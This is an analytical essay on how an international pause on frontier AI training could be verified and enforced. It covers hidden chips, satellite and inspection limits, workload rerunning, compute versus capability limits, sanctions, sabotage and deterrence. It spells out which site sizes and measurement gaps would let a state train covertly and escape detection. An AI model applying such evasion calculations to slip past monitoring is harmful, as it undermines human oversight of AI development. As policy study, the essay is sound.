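Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but this does not establish where the chips are. Its separate catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. One secret data centre containing all of these could complete a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP in less than a month. They are almost certainly scattered, but a small fraction of them would be enough to break a strict limit.

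Satellites are best at finding large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Sites with 1,000 chips look much like other commercial buildings, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites, because a great many ordinary businesses draw more than a tenth of a megawatt. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than that, while only 335 to 1,325 draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all.

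How much this matters depends on how quickly a site of each size could break the treaty. The following times are simple arithmetic and don't come from any of the proposals. An H100 has a peak speed of about $10^{15}$ operations a second. At half that speed, $n$ chips take

$$t = \frac{C}{n \times 5 \times 10^{14}} \text{ seconds}$$

to perform $C$ operations. Sixteen chips, the most that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, would need about two weeks to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and four years to reach $10^{24}$. Scher and colleagues give half these times because they assume less precise arithmetic, which the chip can do twice as fast.

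| H100s at one site | Time to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{27}$ FLOP | Could outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 4,000 years | Almost never |
| 100 | 8 months | 630 years | Rarely |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 63 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 6 years | Usually, unless someone hides it |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 8 months | Yes, unless someone hides it very well |

Koopmanschap and Barten think other countries could not rule out that a government was hiding a site with as many as 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They warn that their estimate of what satellites can see rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Still, outside detection seems fairly well suited to a limit near $10^{27}$ FLOP, like the one for MacAskill's coalition, but it is poorly suited to MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, which a site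 with 1,000 chips could pass in about three weeks.

Governments can find much smaller sites at home. They can require owners to report their chips, compare the reports with sales records, question technicians and run sting operations against smugglers. Scher and colleagues expect governments to register sites with more than 10,000 chips on the first day of the agreement, those with 1,000 by the tenth day and those with 100 by the hundredth. They expect registering clusters of 16 chips to take until the second year. But their draft treaty gives countries only 120 days to gather all clusters of more than 16 chips into monitored sites, which looks unrealistic given their own schedule.

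These methods are good for catching companies and smugglers, but they don't help much when the government itself is hiding the chips. Foreign inspectors would then have to rely on satellites, spies, defectors and the sales records of foreign suppliers.

### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them or their essential parts. Under the MIRI draft, monitors would track each AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and count a broken chip as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Any factory the monitors could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

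No such international system exists, but most of it requires only inspectors, serial numbers and good records. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent for watching factories. It let American and Soviet inspectors monitor the gates of former missile plants for 13 years and, in some cases, X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile.

Chips are much smaller than missiles, so some would probably go missing in transit. If factories made ten million a year and 0.1% disappeared, someone could collect 10,000 a year. A secret factory is less of a worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think frontier AI chips are too complex to make covertly, although this could change if much simpler chips became good enough.

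Tracking would also gradually reduce the problem of hidden chips. AI chips last about four years, and a secret project that could not replace them would lose computing power as they failed. The first few years of a treaty might therefore be the most dangerous, unless better training methods let the project do more with its remaining chips.

### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors inside a data centre can easily tell what it is. They can already count the chips, check serial numbers and install cameras and seals, much as the IAEA does at nuclear sites. Permanent government inspectors at private sites would not be new, since every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States has two. The MIRI draft would let companies keep their chips and leave those in large data centres where they are.

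A government could most easily hide a violation at a military or intelligence site, yet the draft allows sensitive sites to admit foreign inspectors less often and rely more on automated monitoring. Governments would probably insist on this exception.

Inspectors would also need to visit suspected sites that a country had not declared. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 of these "challenge inspections" a year in each country. However, the Executive Council must approve each one, so the United States and China could each veto inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it.

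Governments have failed to agree on inspections before. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests in early 1963 differed only in the number of yearly inspections on Soviet territory. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. That summer they settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to detect. An AI treaty could make a similar compromise by starting with a limit high enough that satellites could help enforce it.

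### Telling training from everyday use

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to find out:

| Method | How it would work | How ready it is | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a record of what it has run | Basic versions are common, but a government could probably defeat them | Some old chips would need replacing |
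| Network taps | A device intercepts data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work | Needs development | Installation on site |
| Sensors | Meters check whether the declared work explains all the power used | Needs development | Installation on site and computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready | A safe way to contact staff |
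| Interviews | Investigators look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Ready | Permission to question staff |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use | No cooperation |

Baker and colleagues think that any one of these, if fully developed, could verify compliance, and that using several would make up for weaknesses in each. But they expect that governments could get around the first three until engineers have done much more work on them. Scher and colleagues estimate that chip features secure enough for a treaty between rivals are two to five years away, and that fitting them to existing chips might take another year or two, so inspectors need physical access until then.

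Sensors would work together with a method called rerunning. A data centre's operator would declare every job and keep records of the intermediate results. Inspectors would pick pieces of this work at random, repeat them on a trusted computer and see whether the results matched. If a fraction $f$ of the pieces were false, checking $k$ of them would expose at least one with probability

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

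If an operator lied about 1% of its declared computing jobs, rerunning 300 of them at random would catch it about 95% of the time. Rerunning can't reveal work that the operator never declared, so inspectors would also estimate the total amount of computing from power measurements. If that estimate were accurate only to within 5%, the operator of a 100,000-chip data centre could secretly use 5,000 chips. These would take less than five days to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, but more than 12 years to reach $10^{27}$.

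A cruder method is to slow the connections between chips. Training currently requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow network cables would allow everyday use but prevent large training runs. Inspectors could install these cables without trusting the chips' software. The method is less reliable for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, because much of that training is running the model.

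The MIRI draft would require owners to switch off any chips if inspectors still could not tell what they were doing. A treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey on the LessWrong forum by David (in Somerville), who is not an expert in the field. Shutting down data centres would also cut off everyday AI services, so better verification technology would make a halt much less disruptive, though governments could in principle enforce one at known sites without it.

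### Checking for banned research

Research on training methods is the hardest activity to check because a few people can do some of it on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues propose that officials interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Probably only hundreds of people are essential to frontier development, so intelligence agencies could follow many of them. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and some of them could learn to do the same work.

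Whistleblowers are also more likely to expose a secret project if more people work on it. If each person had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project with 1,000 staff would have a 63% chance of being exposed that year, while one with 50 staff would have a 5% chance. If AI systems did much of the research, fewer people would need to know about it.

Large projects can stay secret too. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected a violation but learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. An AI treaty with inspections might do better, since the 1972 treaty had none. But the case suggests that potential whistleblowers in an authoritarian state are much less likely to come forward than the calculation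 assumes.

Inspectors could find some indirect evidence of forbidden research in the code for approved training runs. An unfamiliar and much more efficient method would probably mean that someone had done such research. Checking the code would help catch careless companies, but a secret project would not submit its code.

### Whether compute still measures capability

Tracking chips makes sense only if computing power is a good guide to what a model can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses large training runs as a proxy for dangerous AI development because people don't understand the dangers well enough to ban only the dangerous work.

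The proxy gets worse as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Simple arithmetic, again not taken from the proposals, shows what this means for the limits. The time needed for a $k$-fold saving is

$$\frac{\ln k}{\ln 3} \text{ years},$$

so a tenfold saving takes about 2.1 years. The gap between the limits of $10^{24}$ and $10^{27}$ FLOP is a factor of 1,000, or about six years of progress. In other words, a model that takes $10^{27}$ FLOP to train today would take only about $10^{24}$ in six years' time.

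Progress may be faster than that. Volunteers in a public competition to train a small language model on fixed hardware cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported in July 2026. That is a 33-fold improvement, or nearly sixfold a year. However, some of it may have come from using the chips more efficiently, which shortens training without reducing the number of operations, and methods that help a small model don't always help a large one.

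AI may also be accelerating its own development. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an investigation of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. If training efficiency also improved twice as fast, it would rise ninefold a year instead of threefold, and the gap between the two limits would be only about three years of progress.

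The newest evidence concerns pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, which measures how badly each predicts a sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

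The compute needed for a given capability isn't necessarily falling seven times as fast. A compute limit would have prevented the improvement in OpenAI's models if it came from using more chips, but the limit would become outdated sooner if it came from better methods. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation, so it's hard to tell how much a limit would have helped.

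The acceleration might also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes partly from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

The earlier, flatter part of the curve may be a bigger problem for compute limits. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI's models became far more capable. Nearly all the progress came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time developers began using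 more reinforcement learning and letting models do more computation per answer.

A treaty's limits on training can include reinforcement learning, as MIRI's proposed limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP on further training of existing models would. But MIRI's training limits do not cover the computation used to run a finished model, so people could get more out of existing models by running more copies or letting them reason for longer. Compute is still a reasonable guide to who can train a new frontier model, since the leading developers keep buying enormous numbers of chips, but it is becoming a worse guide to what a country with fewer chips can do.

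### Lower limits, research bans and capability limits

The MAGIC proposal would lower the limit over time, which would mean looking for ever smaller sites. If efficiency improved threefold each year, the number of chips needed to train a given model in a month would fall from 1,000 to 100 in 2.1 years.

Governments could instead slow the improvement by restricting research, as the MIRI draft does. If a ban cut the rate from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, a tenfold saving would take 5.7 years instead of 2.1. But the treaty would then depend heavily on a research ban, the part inspectors are least able to check. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much such a ban would slow progress.

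A third possibility is to limit what models can do, however much compute they use. OpenAI suggests common limits, based partly on log-perplexity, that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70. Such a limit would still apply if a new method made training efficient enough to stay under a compute limit, and a developer could check the score during training and stop before crossing it.

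But log-perplexity doesn't reflect improvements in reasoning, and companies measure it on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Tests of particular abilities have problems too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure.

Inspectors can only test models they know about. Capability limits could therefore improve the rules for declared developers, but inspectors would still need to track chips to find undeclared ones. A treaty could sensibly use computing power to decide whom to inspect and capability tests to help decide what those developers may do.

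### How much detection a moratorium needs

Nobody can guarantee to catch every violation. American arms negotiators in the 1980s used a more practical standard of detecting any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side its benefits. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, likewise argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking.

A site with 10,000 chips could pass MIRI's limit in about two days, so other countries would have to find it before the training run began. After passing the limit, though, a secret project would probably still need much more research and computing to build anything as dangerous as superintelligence.

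Suppose a secret project needs 24 months to build a dangerous system, and other countries need six months to stop it after finding it. They then have 18 months to find it, and need about a 12% chance of detection each month to have a 90% chance of finding it in time. If the project already has its chips and needs only nine months, the other countries have three months to find it and need a 54% chance each month. A slow response also leaves less time for detection. If governments took 15 months to act, as the Security Council did over Iran, they would have only nine months to find the 24-month project and would need a 23% chance each month.

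Deterring a government may take less than this. In the earlier example of two rivals with a 10% risk of losing control, racing alone was worth 25 to each country, compared with 0 for a shared halt. If a country caught cheating ended up with -50, a detection rate above one third would make cheating worse on average than halting. But a moratorium that lasts for decades has to work even when deterrence fails. If some government made one serious attempt every ten years and inspectors caught 90% of attempts in time, the chance of at least one success within 50 years would be 41%. Keeping that chance below 10% would require a detection rate of about 98%.

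A short pause needs good verification, and a long one needs extremely good verification, perhaps of sites far smaller than satellites can reliably find. Scher and colleagues believed in late 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that better AI or new training methods could undermine it. Koopmanschap and Barten's findings suggest that a 98% detection rate is unachievable for a hidden site with 1,000 chips. The Economist has suggested that enforcing limits on AI training could be harder than tracking nuclear stockpiles, according to 72news.ru's *Economist признал ограничение развития ИИ сложнее контроля ядерных вооружений*. 72news.ru also reports that The Future Society, a non-profit, thinks monitoring is feasible only with significant investment and more research.

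Some of that research can be done before there is a treaty. Panda wants governments to prepare the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines how far the two sides could cooperate on checking each other's AI commitments.

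## What could be done about violators and countries outside the treaty

A country that breaks a compute limit might finish a dangerous system within months, so other governments need a response that works faster. The draft by Scher and colleagues lists responses that escalate from diplomacy to military attacks, and it lets a government skip the early steps in an emergency. The speeds in this table are rough guesses and don't come from any of the proposals.

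| Response | Who could use it | Legal basis | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Any party | The treaty | Days, if the violator cooperates |
| Loss of benefits | The treaty organisation or its members | The treaty | Hours for online access to AI, months for money |
| Chip export controls | Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines | Their own laws | Days to impose, years to have their full effect |
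| Sanctions | Any government, or the Security Council on behalf of all UN members | National law or the UN Charter | Months or years |
| Sabotage | Countries with capable intelligence agencies | Doubtful | Days if they have prepared, but may only cause delay |
| Force | Countries with long-range weapons | Security Council approval or a disputed claim of self-defence | Hours once leaders decide |

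### Complaints, lost benefits and chip embargoes

Consultation is useful mainly for honest mistakes, such as a company miscounting its FLOP. A government that is cheating on purpose would benefit from the delay. If the Executive Council in the MIRI draft found a government's explanation unconvincing, it could demand more monitoring, require the government to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend an attack.

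Members could also cut the violator off from the treaty's benefits, such as the profits and models that MacAskill proposes sharing with countries in good standing. This would hurt countries with no advanced AI of their own, but a government that expected to have superintelligence in six months would have little need for older models.

A chip embargo stops a country from importing new chips, but the country can keep using those it already has. If a quarter of its chips failed each year, it would still have about 87% of them after six months. Embargoes are therefore more useful against countries that have not yet bought many chips. Scher and colleagues would forbid countries outside the treaty to own or operate chips without supervision if those chips could lead to superintelligence, and would have treaty members control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. These measures could keep most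 countries from reaching $10^{27}$ FLOP. They would be much less reliable at $10^{24}$ FLOP, since smugglers would need to bring in only about a thousand chips.

### How the Montreal Protocol got everyone to join

Trade limits can punish countries, but they can also give them a reason to join a treaty. The Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. From 1990 its parties banned CFC imports from countries outside the treaty. They later stopped exporting CFCs to those countries and buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose most of its suppliers and customers. This threat seems to have influenced South Korea, which exported cars and appliances and joined in 1992.

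China and India wanted help with the cost of complying before they joined the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1990 its members agreed to create a fund, paid for by richer countries, and China and India both joined the treaty within two years. The fund has since approved more than 4 billion dollars for projects in poorer countries, which also got an extra ten years to comply. Every UN member now belongs to the protocol.

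An AI treaty could copy the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with non-members and helped poorer members pay to comply. Parties could refuse to trade chips and AI services with countries outside the treaty. They could also pay for poorer members' inspectors and access to approved models. These measures might well bring in most of the world, but advanced AI would be much harder to give up than CFCs were.

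Companies found cheap replacements for many uses of CFCs. Spray cans could use other gases, and electronics firms found they could clean many circuit boards with water. DuPont, the largest producer, could make and sell substitutes, so it had less to fear from a ban that also applied to its competitors. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the limits would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1 trillion, even if no other country acted. A government that expects to gain this much from the limits hardly needs the threat of sanctions to accept them.

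Existing models and narrow scientific tools are the closest substitutes for the advanced AI that a moratorium would prohibit. They could provide much of what customers want, and companies might even earn more from them if nobody had to pay for the next training run. But a government racing to gain an advantage over its rivals would not get one from products that its rivals could also use.

Some factories broke the CFC rules. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell quickly after the Chinese government cracked down. The five-year delay in detection was tolerable because the ozone layer takes decades to recover. A secret AI project could finish in much less time, and it would leave no trace in the air for scientists to measure.

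### What sanctions did to Iran's nuclear programme

The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, when Iran had a few hundred centrifuges for enriching uranium. In 2012 the council's panel of experts found that sanctions were slowing Iran's purchases of some critical items but that enrichment continued. By late 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges. Much tougher American and European sanctions had by then roughly halved its oil exports. They probably helped to produce the agreement that limited the programme in 2015, almost nine years after the first UN sanctions.

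The Iran nuclear agreement included a way to restore UN sanctions that no veto could block. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious violation, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. An AI treaty could use the same procedure if the Security Council approved the sanctions in advance, which would shorten the response from months or years to weeks. Some countries might still not enforce the sanctions, since Russia and China rejected the return of those on Iran as invalid.

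### Sabotage and force

In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that countries in a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike (cited in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*). Scher and colleagues propose a procedure for such action. A party with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not take territory or overthrow the government. Other parties would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards, though the United States or China could probably veto any criticism of its own attacks.

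The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right to self-defence against armed attack, but training a model is not an armed attack. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. Parties to an AI treaty could agree in advance to accept attacks on their own illegal data centres, though lawyers would dispute the limits of that consent. The parties could not give up the rights of a country that had never joined, and the Charter overrides treaties that conflict with it.

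Sabotage is easier to deny than bombing but often does less damage. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built together, destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010. According to the MIRI essay, it probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI developers also save copies of a model throughout training, so after an attack they could resume from an earlier copy.

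Bombing would do more lasting damage because chips are hard to replace, but it would not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere or the researchers' knowledge. An attack could also end the inspections that other countries relied on, as happened in Iran in 2025.

### When the violator is the United States or China

None of these responses works well against the United States and China, the countries most likely to build superintelligence. Both have a veto in the Security Council and would have one under the MIRI draft. Both could also retaliate against sanctions. When China restricted exports of rare-earth metals in April 2025 in response to American tariffs, Ford had to close a Chicago car factory for a week in May because it ran short of magnets. That was quick for a sanction, but closing car factories would not prevent a country from training an AI system.

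Each country's restraint would then depend on what it expected the other to do. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because a rival that succeeded would either dominate everyone else or lose control of its AI. If every government knows this, they say, none has much reason to race. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

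The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could retaliate. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, MAIM differs because it threatens an attack before the rival finishes its AI project. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The attacker would start with small acts of sabotage and use missiles only if these failed. MAIM could exist without a treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja think inspections and agreed steps for escalation would make it more stable. Its proponents also want data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

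Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three steps, using the case in which the United States is ahead:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70% likely).
2. If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. If both are true, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

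Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But the second step already includes a delay of that length, so on these numbers the chance of the delay is $0.7 \times 0.6 = 42\%$, and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. Either figure is a weak guarantee for a moratorium that has to last for decades.

### Knowing when to strike

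Hendrycks suggests the trigger should be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. The MIRI essay objects that AI's share of research grows gradually, so a country could keep taking small steps without clearly crossing the line. The last steps might also be too fast for anyone to respond. The threat of attack is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a government needs those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a much clearer trigger, since everyone would know about a nuclear attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than MAIM's supporters admit.

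Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite projections that an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for mild sabotage as a warning. The power grid example is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because a rival would gain far less from attacking the grid than it might from superintelligence.

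Uncertainty could also make a government attack too soon. Suppose it believes with probability $p$ that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, which would cost it $L$. Attacking costs $W$ on average, including the risk of war, and stops the project with probability $s$. Attacking is the better choice when

$$p\,s\,L > W.$$

If losing is ten times as bad as attacking, and attacks succeed half the time, the government should attack once $p$ is above 20%. At that point there is still an 80% chance that the rival isn't about to win. Mazarr warns of this danger in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where he describes a "hair-trigger" balance between paranoid governments. He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

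According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, AI projects would need enough security to keep their technology from terrorists, but not so much that rival governments could no longer spy on them and sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became too secure for covert sabotage, rivals would have only the threat of missiles left. Keeping security within that range would be hard, especially as AI gets better at finding and fixing software flaws.

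The MIRI essay would instead set the trigger much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or the data centres that gather them. Other countries can observe these more easily than an AI's capabilities. A compute treaty would therefore make MAIM more workable, since governments would argue about how many chips are in a building rather than whether research had become fully automated. However, countries would have to give up some AI development that might have been harmless.

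Mazarr prefers that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up with each other's progress, and protect their data centres and infrastructure. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so that neither country faces sudden defeat. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes to prevent conflict, by making the AI industry harder to disrupt. These plans might well reduce the risk of war, but they would not enforce a halt. They also depend on gradual progress, and automated research could make progress much less gradual.

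### Adding an international computing body

The 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence would pair MAIM with an international organisation that would run a few large computing sites. The organisation could cut a violator off first from the best models, then from all advanced models, and finally from computing power. Its members would also have remote off-switches, which perhaps 30% of them acting together could use. As a last resort, any member with the means could bomb a site.

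The off-switches are the best part of this plan because they could stop a project within hours without killing anyone, and 30% of members could trigger them even if the United States or China objected. If the 30% threshold were based on computing power instead of membership, the United States could block a shutdown, since all other countries together have only about 28% of computing power. But the switches would be useless against hidden chips or a government that had secretly disabled them. The two leading countries would also have to put their chips under the system while they were still ahead, which would ask at least as much of them as joining a moratorium.

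### Whether enforcement could cause the war it is meant to prevent

A treaty that authorises air strikes on a nuclear power's data centres could start a nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that this danger comes from the AI race, because a government that fears a rival's superintelligence may attack with or without a treaty, and without one it would have worse information. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly warns that countries might start a preventive conflict if they thought the United States would use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

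*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. Both countries' economies grow most if they cooperate, but in the basic version each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of striking first makes the game less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of AI. This supports the reply that the race is dangerous, although the game's payoffs are assumptions and can't show how likely a war is.

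In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Burdette and Demelash say they think war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a country is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. If they are right, a treaty that prevented any monopoly would remove the more probable cause of war, but threatening force to enforce it could create a new one.

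Let $w$ be the chance of war in a race without a treaty. With a treaty, suppose there is a chance $v$ of a violation serious enough for others to consider force, and a chance $e$ that their response leads to war. If the treaty otherwise ends the race, it makes war less likely only when

$$v\,e < w.$$

If $v$ is 20% and $e$ is 25%, the treaty carries a 5% risk of war. That is an improvement if the race would have carried a 10% risk, but not if it would have carried only 2%. Even then, a government might accept the extra three percentage points if it believed the treaty prevented a larger risk of extinction. Inspections would reduce both $v$ and the number of attacks based on mistakes.

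The risk also depends on which violations could lead to an attack. A data centre with 100,000 chips can pass $10^{24}$ FLOP in about six hours, so bombing it would probably come too late to stop that run, and would be disproportionate if the model was no better than those already in use. The MIRI draft requires attacks to be necessary and proportionate, but it also treats exceeding its low limits as an unacceptable step towards superintelligence. It would be safer to answer small violations with inspections, fines and confiscation of chips, and to consider force only against a project that had refused inspectors and was close to automating AI research.
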